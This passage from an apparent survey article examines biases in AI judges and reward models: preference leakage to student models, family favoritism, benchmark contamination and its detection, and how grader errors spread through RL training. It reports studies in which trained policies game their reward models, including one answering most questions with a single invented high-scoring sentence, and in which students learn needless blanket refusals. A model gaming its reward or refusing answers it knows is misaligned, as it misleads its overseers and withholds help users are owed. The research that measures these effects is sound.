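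Mixing in other data weakens the effect. The researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share written by the original model from 10% to 100%, filling the rest with answers from humans or various other models. The score rose with the original model's share, and the effect did not disappear below any threshold.

The evidence on student size is less clear. The paper's first version reported that larger students caused more bias, based on one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Li and colleagues then tested 13 students from the Llama and Qwen families and concluded the opposite. On AlpacaEval, where no ties distort the bias score, the score fell from 18.2% to 15.8% between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 students. For Qwen-3, it fell from 23.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 17.2% at 4 billion, then rose to 19.4% at 14 billion.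 Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. Small students' answers may also be equally poor more often, which would leave the judge little besides style to compare.

Mathematics questions had the lowest score, at 7.7%, compared with 21.0% for writing and 31.4% for programming. Li and colleagues say that leakage is worse on subjective questions, and they count programming as subjective because a task can have many good solutions. But people can check a program by running it, so taste hardly explains a judge's bias there. The judge may be unable to tell whether the code works, as with the long programs in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

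### How the preference gets through, and attempts to stop it

Judges apparently don't need to recognize their students to favor them. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which one came from its student, a model trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's score is too far below 50% to be guessing. Perhaps it tended to pick the better answer, which would usually be wrong because its students usually lost.

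A small BERT classifier could tell which of three student models had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers do carry identifiable traces. When the researchers rewrote answers to remove those traces, the leakage score fell notably for the two pairs of judges with the strongest leakage. Changing style or formatting reduced it most, while swapping words for synonyms had little effect. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the recognition test, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

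To compare remedies, they used existing human verdicts and a measure called Error Bias. Like the formula Wataoka and colleagues used for self-preference, Error Bias compares how often the judge agrees with people when they picked the target (the answer the judge may favor) with how often it agrees when they picked the other answer.

GPT-4's bias started at 17.8 points. Warning it to be impartial raised the bias to 18.3, and paraphrasing the text raised it to 18.7, in line with the small effect of changing words. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6, while subtracting one overall correction raised it to 20.7. Only a correction estimated on a separate set of similar comparisons helped much, reducing the bias to 7.3.

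These figures may not measure preference leakage, because Li and colleagues describe the comparisons in two ways. In the main text, one of the answers comes from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. In the appendix, GPT-4 is the target and wrote one answer, while a student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the comparisons test self-preference, and the figures overstate the bias, because noisy votes inflate this measure for a model that usually wins, as GPT-4 would against Vicuna. If Vicuna was the target and usually lost, noise would push the figure below zero, so 17.8 would be strong evidence of bias.

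### Judges trained on a teacher's verdicts

The judge can also be a student of another model. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so many developers had it grade a few thousand comparisons and trained a small open model to reproduce its verdicts and explanations. If GPT-4 favored its own answers, the small judge could learn to favor GPT-4's answers too. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) calls this teacher preference bias.

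In one study, researchers trained Mistral-7B on up to 3,400 comparisons from a public dataset, once with GPT-4's verdicts and explanations and once with GPT-3.5's. They tested for bias with pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately bad answer, such as one that was off-topic or had factual errors, and another model had written a better one.

| Judge | Accuracy on deliberately bad GPT-4 answers | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
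|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no training as a judge | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 18.2% | 70.0% |

GPT-4 was a slightly better teacher on ordinary comparisons but a worse one on this test. All three judges, including the one with no teacher, scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the failure comes from how deceptive the bad answers are. The choice of teacher accounts for about 9 points. Even that difference might not reflect a preference for GPT-4's writing in particular, because GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the test, and a judge that had learned to reward polish and detail from any author would fail in the same way. Testing the judges on bad answers that another model wrote to the same instructions would distinguish the two explanations.

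The teachers' written explanations matter as well as their verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which both teachers had picked the same winner, which left the explanations as the only difference. The judge trained by GPT-4 still did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. The researchers infer that verdicts and explanations both contribute, since the gap had shrunk, but in a second dataset it grew slightly, from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

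Their remedy brings in another model, the assistant, in three steps:

1. The assistant grades the same comparisons. A separate model trains on cases where teacher and assistant agree, and the researchers use its implied rewards to drop comparisons with a small margin.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take them into account.
3. The small judge trains on what remains.

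With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on the bad GPT-4 answers rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose to 71.5%. Filtering verdicts alone gave 27.4% on the bad answers, and rewriting explanations alone gave 33.5%. Accuracy dropped to 27.7% with a lower filter threshold and to 23.9% with a higher one. The filter appears to have scored comparisons it had trained on for three epochs, which makes its margins on those comparisons less reliable.

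A simpler change worked almost as well. A judge trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, with no GPT-4 involved, got 36.0% on the bad answers and 71.5% on MT-Bench, compared with 37.3% and 71.6% for the full method with Qwen as the assistant. The full method preserved more of GPT-4's advantage on some other tests, such as RewardBench, where it scored 94.5% and the judge trained only on Qwen's verdicts scored 91.5%.

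### Family preference without a known student

Judges may favor their relatives even when nobody has deliberately trained one model on another's answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for this with 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three trained people. The same nine models then rated all of the answers. The researchers fitted a regression:

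judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its relatives' answers

The analysis also accounted for differences between the qualities that the judges rated, such as helpfulness and correctness. Judges in the GPT and Claude families gave related models a bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bias toward a judge's own answers was about that large.

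If the human scores are noisy, a regression like this only partly corrects for quality, and some of the remaining quality difference can look like a family bonus for strong models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by replacing the human scores with those of judges from other families, and by dropping the two weakest models. The GPT and Claude bonuses remained after both changes.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) was designed so that no judge graded its own answers. A judge from each of four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. If a judge's verdict changed when the order changed, each answer got half a win.

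An obvious way to measure bias is to subtract a judge's average support for other families from its support for its own. This "naive" measure mixes bias with the quality of each family's answers. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
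| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored related models by the same amount. The naive measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair only because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Across the four families, judges favored related models by an average of 6.7 points.

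Awuni and colleagues also report that the effect remains when they control for blind human verdicts. This control adds little, because the design had already ruled out quality as an explanation. The human verdict on a pair is the same for all four judges, so it can't explain why one of them favors related models. A more useful test would be whether judges disagree with people more often when a related model is involved.

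Familiarity is the most likely explanation for why judges favor answers from their own family. Judges had a perplexity of about 2 on those answers and about 4 on the others. When the researchers controlled for this difference in predictability, the coefficient for family fell by 61% but remained significant. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, since some other property could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to a judge from the same family.

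The measured lift would probably have been larger if the judges had been more consistent. They chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Each reversal counts as an even split, which hides any family preference in that pair. Random indecision can't explain a reversal rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Gemma was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the lift was 21.1 points, but these pairs are a selected group and include relatively few of Gemma's verdicts.

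### Separating the writer from the judge

Training with a judge's help can produce real improvements. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that search systems built with a language-model judge also do better when people assess the results. But if the same judge grades the systems, its scores mix real improvement with how well the systems fit that judge.

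Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, used separate judges for training and evaluation when they trained a system to choose culturally fitting children's stories. One judge supplied all the training scores. A judge from another model family graded only the final results, on requests kept out of training, and wasn't used to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The system therefore couldn't raise its grade by learning the second judge's preferences from that judge's own scores.

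A model can still learn tastes that the two judges share, for example because both judges trained on answers from the same older model. The inheritance experiment suggests that a style can survive at least one extra generation of students. Choosing an unrelated judge therefore requires knowing both models' ancestry, which developers seldom publish in full. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a standard way to document this ancestry, including which models generated a system's training data and which ranked its answers.

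## When the labeler's own test was in its training data

Developers choosing a reward model or a judge usually start by comparing scores on a public benchmark. If a labeler was trained on the benchmark's items, its score may be too high, and a developer may choose that labeler even if it has any of the distortions described so far.

RewardBench measures how accurately a reward model picks the chosen answer over the rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. The overall score averages four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (pairs meant to mislead), Safety, and Reasoning, which covers math and code. Many of the prompts come from older public datasets, which makes leaks more likely. A leak of the prompts alone should matter much less than one that includes the verdicts.

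### Searching for shared runs of words

Researchers usually check for contamination by searching for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that occur in both the training data and the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, published a script that does this for prompts only. It flags any training prompt that shares a run of 7 to 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and it counts the shared runs to find the closest matches. An unbroken shared passage of L words, where L is at least 13, contains L − 6 runs of seven words, L − 7 runs of eight, and so on down to L − 12 runs of thirteen, for a total of 7L − 63.

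The highest count Lambert reports is 2,128, which corresponds to a shared passage of 313 words and can't be a coincidence. But seven words are enough for a match, so two unrelated programming prompts could match because both contain "write a function that takes a list of integers".

### The Skywork case

In 2024 Skywork AI published the roughly 82,000 preference pairs used to train its two reward models, the larger of which topped RewardBench. Lambert then found that the dataset overlapped with the benchmark, as he described in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. *Skywork-Reward* reports that 5,402 training prompts matched RewardBench prompts.

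Most of the overlap was in a part of the dataset called Magpie Ultra. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation, and the model writes a message that a user might have sent. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the prompts in Magpie Ultra, and Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained it on some of the prompts that RewardBench also uses. The 313-word passage, for instance, is a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Other prompts had gone from training data into the benchmark, because one of RewardBench's sources had borrowed them from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

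Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining 77,000 or so pairs as version 0.2. It also ran Lambert's script on two other popular preference datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

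The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 benchmark prompts still had a match elsewhere in the dataset. Many of the matches are probably stock phrases, since Preference 700K has 19 matching training prompts for every matching benchmark prompt, which would be a lot if they were all copies.

### Why the cleaned data gave higher scores

Skywork retrained both reward models on version 0.2. If the overlap had inflated their scores, the scores should have fallen, but both rose slightly:

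| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| 8B, cleaned | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| 27B, original | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 27B, cleaned | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

In Lambert's breakdown, 530 of the 673 matching benchmark prompts are in math and code, so any benefit from exposure should have been largest in the Reasoning scores. Both models scored higher in that category without the matching pairs.

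The overlap probably had so little effect because it involved only prompts. Llama 3.1 405B had written new answers to them, and another reward model, ArmoRM, had picked the preferred ones. So the training pairs didn't necessarily contain RewardBench's answers or its verdicts. This explains why the scores didn't fall, but it doesn't explain why they rose.

Skywork suggests that the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. However, the company checked the contaminated prompts by hand and found no obvious difference from the others, and it did not examine the answers closely. The retraining also differed in that Skywork used a small validation set from the cleaned Magpie data to decide when to stop, which it doesn't mention doing for the original models. That difference alone could move a score by half a point.

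Chance could also explain this. On *RewardBench 2*, the newer test with mostly fresh prompts, the order is reversed, with the original 27B model scoring 75.8 and the cleaned one 75.3. The original 8B model scores 73.1 there, and Liu and colleagues give 71.8 for its cleaned version. If the original models' scores had been inflated, those models should look worse on fresh prompts, but they look slightly better than the cleaned ones. The simplest reading is that the cleaning made no real difference. Skywork also trained on a version of the data without any of the matching prompts and got virtually the same results, so the 460 remaining matches can't be what kept the scores up.

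Contamination is not harmless in general. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the pretraining data of language models. Four repetitions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining pretraining. A reward model trained on preference data that contains test items has no such period afterward in which to forget them.

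### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback

A more serious overlap affects UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. To teach truthfulness, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) included every question from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Four models answered each question, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Cui and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's reference answers make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether a model's expressed confidence is justified.

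Training a reward model on these ratings therefore exposes it to the test questions and to verdicts that the test's own answers may have influenced. This is much closer to giving it the answer key than anything in the Skywork overlap.

Cui and colleagues searched for contamination using runs of 13 words and removed 48 samples. But they checked only a few test sets, and advised other researchers to compare UltraFeedback with their own tests before using it. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, noticed the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback and left out the TruthfulQA results of every model trained on it. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert reported the problem to the maintainers of a public leaderboard and named the chat model Zephyr-7b-beta as one of those affected. The maintainers asked for a list of models to flag and later closed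 the discussion for inactivity.

Cleaned versions of the dataset now exist, but the original is still in use. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for example, uses all of UltraFeedback's prompts. The contamination doesn't affect evaluations that leave out TruthfulQA. For those that include it, the size of the boost is unknown because Ivison and colleagues dropped the affected scores without estimating the inflation.

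### What a harder benchmark can show

*RewardBench 2* (2025) was partly a response to such overlaps. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, though contamination of the older test may not account for all of the drop.

The format changed along with the prompts. Most items now have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any single wrong one with probability p, and the three comparisons are independent. It then passes the item with probability p³, so a score of 94 would fall to 83 even if the comparisons were no harder. The table applies this rule to some labelers' scores on the first benchmark.

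| Labeler | RewardBench | Predicted by the rule | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, original | 93.8 | 82.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 |
| Skywork 8B, original | 92.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |

The rule is crude because wrong answers to the same prompt are not independent and the new benchmark scores one of its six categories differently. Still, the change of format could account for more than half of the drop. The Skywork models score 6 to 9 points below the prediction, but the two general-purpose judges do not fall below it. The Skywork models' old scores may have been inflated, or the new items may be harder in areas where reward models are weak. The original 27B model, for instance, gets only 40.3% on items that test precise instructions.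 The new benchmark changed the prompts, format and difficulty at the same time, so nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed. Finding out would require new items matched to the old ones in format and difficulty.

Scores can also be inflated without any leak. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on it and on the original RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for its researchers' own, and suggests that those developers had fitted their models to the original. Developers can do this through their choice of training data alone. Skywork raised its 27B model's RewardBench score to 96.8 by further selecting its training pairs, but held the model back, partly because it couldn't tell whether the model was better or just overfitted. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training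 data, so a quirk in one popular dataset can raise scores across much of a leaderboard.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that RewardBench's design favors reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

Rewording the old items is a fairer comparison, because the difficulty should stay about the same. *reWordBench* (2025) did this and found that leading reward models lost substantial accuracy, sometimes falling well below chance. The cleaned Skywork 27B model reversed its preference on one item after a change of only a few words. These failures are a problem for anyone who uses the models as labelers, but they don't prove contamination, because a model that is sensitive to wording would also lose accuracy on rewordings of items it had never seen.

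### How reliable detection is

Even developers who have the training data can miss a leak. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search of all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks, and acknowledges that the search would miss paraphrased or translated items. Looser matching can flag generic phrases that aren't leaks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a filter avoids this by also requiring a shared detail, such as a title or a name, unless the whole prompt matches. The filter removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using a language model to judge whether a training sample would give an unfair advantage on a benchmark question. This can catch a training problem whose solution reveals the benchmark's answer, even if the wording is different.

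Without access to the training data, researchers have to look in the model itself for traces of the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for doing this. They trained models on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, along with worked solutions, and checked whether each method could tell that half from the other. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%.

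The best detection method initially reached 89% on a model based on Qwen2.5-7B. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems, it fell to 80%, and several others fell to around 60% or lower. The contaminated model kept most of its advantage, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages on clean data only. Detection was even harder when the contamination came last, in models that could already reason at length. Contamination raised one of these models' scores by almost 12 points, while most detection methods did little better than guessing.

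Standard reward models are even harder to examine than these question-answering models, because many detection methods rely on the text a model generates or the probability it gives to each word, and a standard reward model outputs only a score. An unusually large margin on a benchmark pair is weak evidence that the model was trained on that pair, because reward models are also confident about many pairs they have never seen. Detection is difficult for other kinds of model too. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable.

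Some leaks are easy to find, however. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models a few solved test questions and let them keep writing after answering the next one. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same tests, with their answers, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the math problems in GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and under 1%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This overcorrects, since ERNIE could presumably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway.

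The result matters for labelers because reward models start out as language models, and RewardBench's code items come from a multilingual version of HumanEval. A reward model built on a language model that was trained on HumanEval could recognize the correct program in a pair even if its preference data contained none of the test items. The study also shows that measured leakage depends greatly on how a match is defined. HumanEval+ has largely the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions, and by the same strict rule only 6% of it leaked from ERNIE.

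### A test of the newer Skywork models

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for contamination in the second generation of Skywork reward models, whose training data the company had not released. Wang used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. The prompts for these questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters. Removing them shouldn't change which answer is correct.

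The strongest model, trained on the largest dataset, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The strongest model went from leading its closest sibling to scoring slightly below it, so it seems to have learned something specific to the format of these items from its extra training data. It could have learned this from the items themselves or from other data in the same format. The sample is also small, and the drops amount to 21 questions for the strongest model and 7 to 9 for the others. Wang calls contamination possible but not definite.

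Rankings of judges are unstable for other reasons too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that some judges' ranks differed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Contamination of one benchmark could cause such a difference, but so could a difference in what the benchmarks measure.

Lambert could find the original overlap only because Skywork had published its data. The RewardBench leaderboard then flagged the models known to have trained on that data. Models are much less likely to be flagged if their developers keep the training data private, so Wang proposes that leaderboards show which developers have released theirs, and that the items in some benchmarks be kept secret.

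## What the trained model inherits from a distorted labeler

Suppose a judge wrongly prefers the vaguer of the two beach summaries. In RLAIF, thousands of other labels will mostly outweigh that label when the reward model trains, unless the model memorizes the pair. Even if it does, the mistake has little influence on how the trained policy summarizes new posts. But if the judge prefers vague summaries of every post about dating, the reward model and the policy can both learn that rule and apply it to new posts.

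*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this distinction in 814 training runs that used the graders' verdicts as rewards, with no reward model in between.

### Learning to answer or abstain

The trained models, or students, were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A student answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". It received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it and 0.5 if it abstained. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. A typical run used 750 training questions, each about five times, and tested the student on about 750 others.

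The graders included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the students' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with errors that the researchers placed by hand. Each of the five judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers chose the threshold for accepting it. At the default threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained students' answers, including many wrong ones, and its students learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tried stricter thresholds. The strictest accepted only 35% of the answers, and a "key-matched" threshold accepted as many as the answer key did.

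### Errors about a single answer

Students memorized the wrong answers that their judges rewarded, but only for the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, which a hash function picked without regard to their meaning. After its student was trained, this grader accepted 83 to 85% of the student's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

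As with reward models, repetition drove the memorization. The share of wrong answers that the judge would accept rose by 12 points after a question's first repeat, and by 24 to 28 points in total by its fifth appearance. Another 100 training steps without more repeats added at most 3 points.

The 9% figure leaves out errors that the judges had in common, because it compares each judge with the others. Those errors carried over more, as did any error that followed a pattern the student could detect:

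| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that the other judges rejected | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that every judge accepted | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

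A labeler's preference for long answers carries over well because a student can write a long answer to any question. In an extreme case, a smaller student found one invented sentence that its judge scored highly and answered 590 of 718 new questions with it.

Correct verdicts about single answers carried over just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared the trained students with a rule that needs no training: sample 32 answers from the untrained student and abstain on the questions where those answers disagree most. Students trained with the answer key did slightly worse than this rule, and those trained with Sonnet did about as well. The grader's knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only select among answers that the student already gives, so it teaches the student few new facts.

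### Errors about a kind of question

Training on labels from the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold made Llama stop naming the capitals of states that no longer exist. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the 270 such capitals on the researchers' list. Afterward it refused to give 98% of them, including the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had got right in all 32 samples. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries. None of the questions on the list had appeared in training. The training set had only 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers.

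To find out whether so few verdicts could have caused the loss, Yue and Vance built an artificial grader that copied the rejections of another strict judge. They then changed only its verdicts on the twelve right answers:

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

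This grader was strict about everything, which is probably why Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals even when the grader accepted all twelve answers. The researchers repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient, key-matched grader. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected them all. Each condition had only three runs, but the results did not overlap, ranging from 0 to 13% in the first and from 79 to 100% in the second. The twelve verdicts involved slightly more training than the number suggests, because the student saw each question about five times and gave eight answers each time. Even so, these twelve were less than 2% of the training questions.

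The reward scheme may explain why the effect was so large. Llama got five of the 17 training questions wrong. If the judge also rejects four of the twelve right answers, answering earns the reward on about 8 of 17 questions, or 47%, which is slightly worse than the 0.5 for abstaining. A student that treats all former states alike then does better by refusing every time. The same reasoning explains how a student can become more extreme than its judge. One judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones, while its student refused 89% and 5%, respectively. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

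The usual measures would not have revealed the problem. In the key-matched test, the students abstained on 6 to 8% of ordinary test questions whether the grader accepted or rejected the twelve answers, and their scores against the answer key differed by less than 3 points out of 100 between the two cases. The students also still knew the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama students trained by the strict judges gave the right answer for 95% of the capitals they had refused to name.

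A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, did not help. It rejected eleven of the twelve answers for one student and ten for the other, and the trained students refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time, so voting could not cancel the error. The five-judge panel was still a better classifier than its members. A looser version would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but the researchers did not train a student with it.

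Strictness alone accounts for some of the refusals. When a grader rejected right answers at random until its students abstained as often overall as the judges' students, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. The judges' Llama students refused 89 to 98%, so the rest of their refusals came from the judges' choice of which answers to reject. Similarly, on new questions of the form "In what country is X?", the judges' Llama students refused 83% of the questions whose answers Llama had been sure of, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after grading with the answer key.

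Enough scattered errors can also do harm. On NQ-open, one of the three question sets, grading against the answer key itself marked 37 to 39% of right answers wrong because the wording did not match. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and students learned to refuse in general. In four of six Qwen runs, the student ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

### What this implies for errors from exposure

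Yue and Vance did not show that the judges' errors came from memorization. The judges mostly had mild doubts and a very strict threshold. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. It also knew the answer to most of the questions on which it had rejected a student's right answer, including 67 to 81% of them on another question set. The experiments show what would probably happen to an error caused by exposure once a labeler had made it.

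A reward model that has memorized one wrong verdict should do limited damage, like the grader that accepted arbitrary answers. A judge that favors a familiar style is more like the grader that accepted long answers, and a policy trained on its grades would probably adopt that style everywhere. If a labeler's knowledge of a whole subject is outdated, the policy could get a whole category of questions wrong.

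This complicates the case for held-out labels. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models rely more on length and other simple cues when grading pairs they have not trained on. Held-out labeling might therefore remove errors that mostly affect one question but add errors that spread to others. Neither study measured which would do more harm.

Whether single errors stayed contained also depended on the training method. In most runs, a penalty kept the student close to its starting point. Without it, 22 to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 39%. The study covered only short factual answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster in any category, so they had nothing to test.

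Labels can pass on mistakes, and research from 2026 found that preference labels can also transmit a judge's own traits to the model that learns from them.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often run the pipeline several times. They collect labels on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The source of the new labels largely determines whether this corrects the labeler's errors or compounds them.

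Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of training in which a separate model supplied the new labels. This large "gold" reward model provided the true scores in place of people, as in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and a much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

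New labels help because they cover the answers in which the policy exploited the previous reward model, so the next reward model can learn to score those answers low. Training on the preference data from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest data or on a fixed number of pairs sampled from all rounds.

Correcting the reward model did not always correct the policy. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though later reward models were trained on new labels. A policy can keep a flaw after the labeler that caused it has improved. The models were small, with a 410-million-parameter policy, and the simulated labeler was correct by definition. If a real labeler had a consistent bias, every round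 would reintroduce it, and the labeler's own scores would not reveal it.

Self-training has no outside source of correction. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a small set of labeled pairs and then had it label a large pool of unlabeled ones. They kept the labels in which the model had at least 80% confidence, trained it on those together with the original labels, and repeated the process. The table gives average scores on RewardBench:

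| Model | Labeled pairs used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM (0.4B) | 0 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | n/a |

The policy also improved. A small language model trained on labels from the self-trained Gemma reward model scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for one trained on labels from the same reward model before self-training. Both scores are low, but the improvement is encouraging.

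The first round uses held-out labels, because the model has not yet trained on the pool. But the method relabels the same pool each round, so from the second round on, the model also grades pairs it has already trained on with its own labels. Suppose it is 85% confident in a wrong label. That label passes the filter, and training treats it as certain, which raises the model's confidence and makes the label pass more easily in the next round. Iterative data smoothing, the method from Zhu and colleagues, instead softens labels that start out as certain.

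He and colleagues acknowledge that a weak starting model could spread its errors in this way, but say the confidence threshold substantially reduces the risk. Their best evidence against runaway errors is that Gemma's stated confidence matched its real accuracy more closely after three rounds. If the model had mainly been reinforcing its own mistakes, the match should have worsened.

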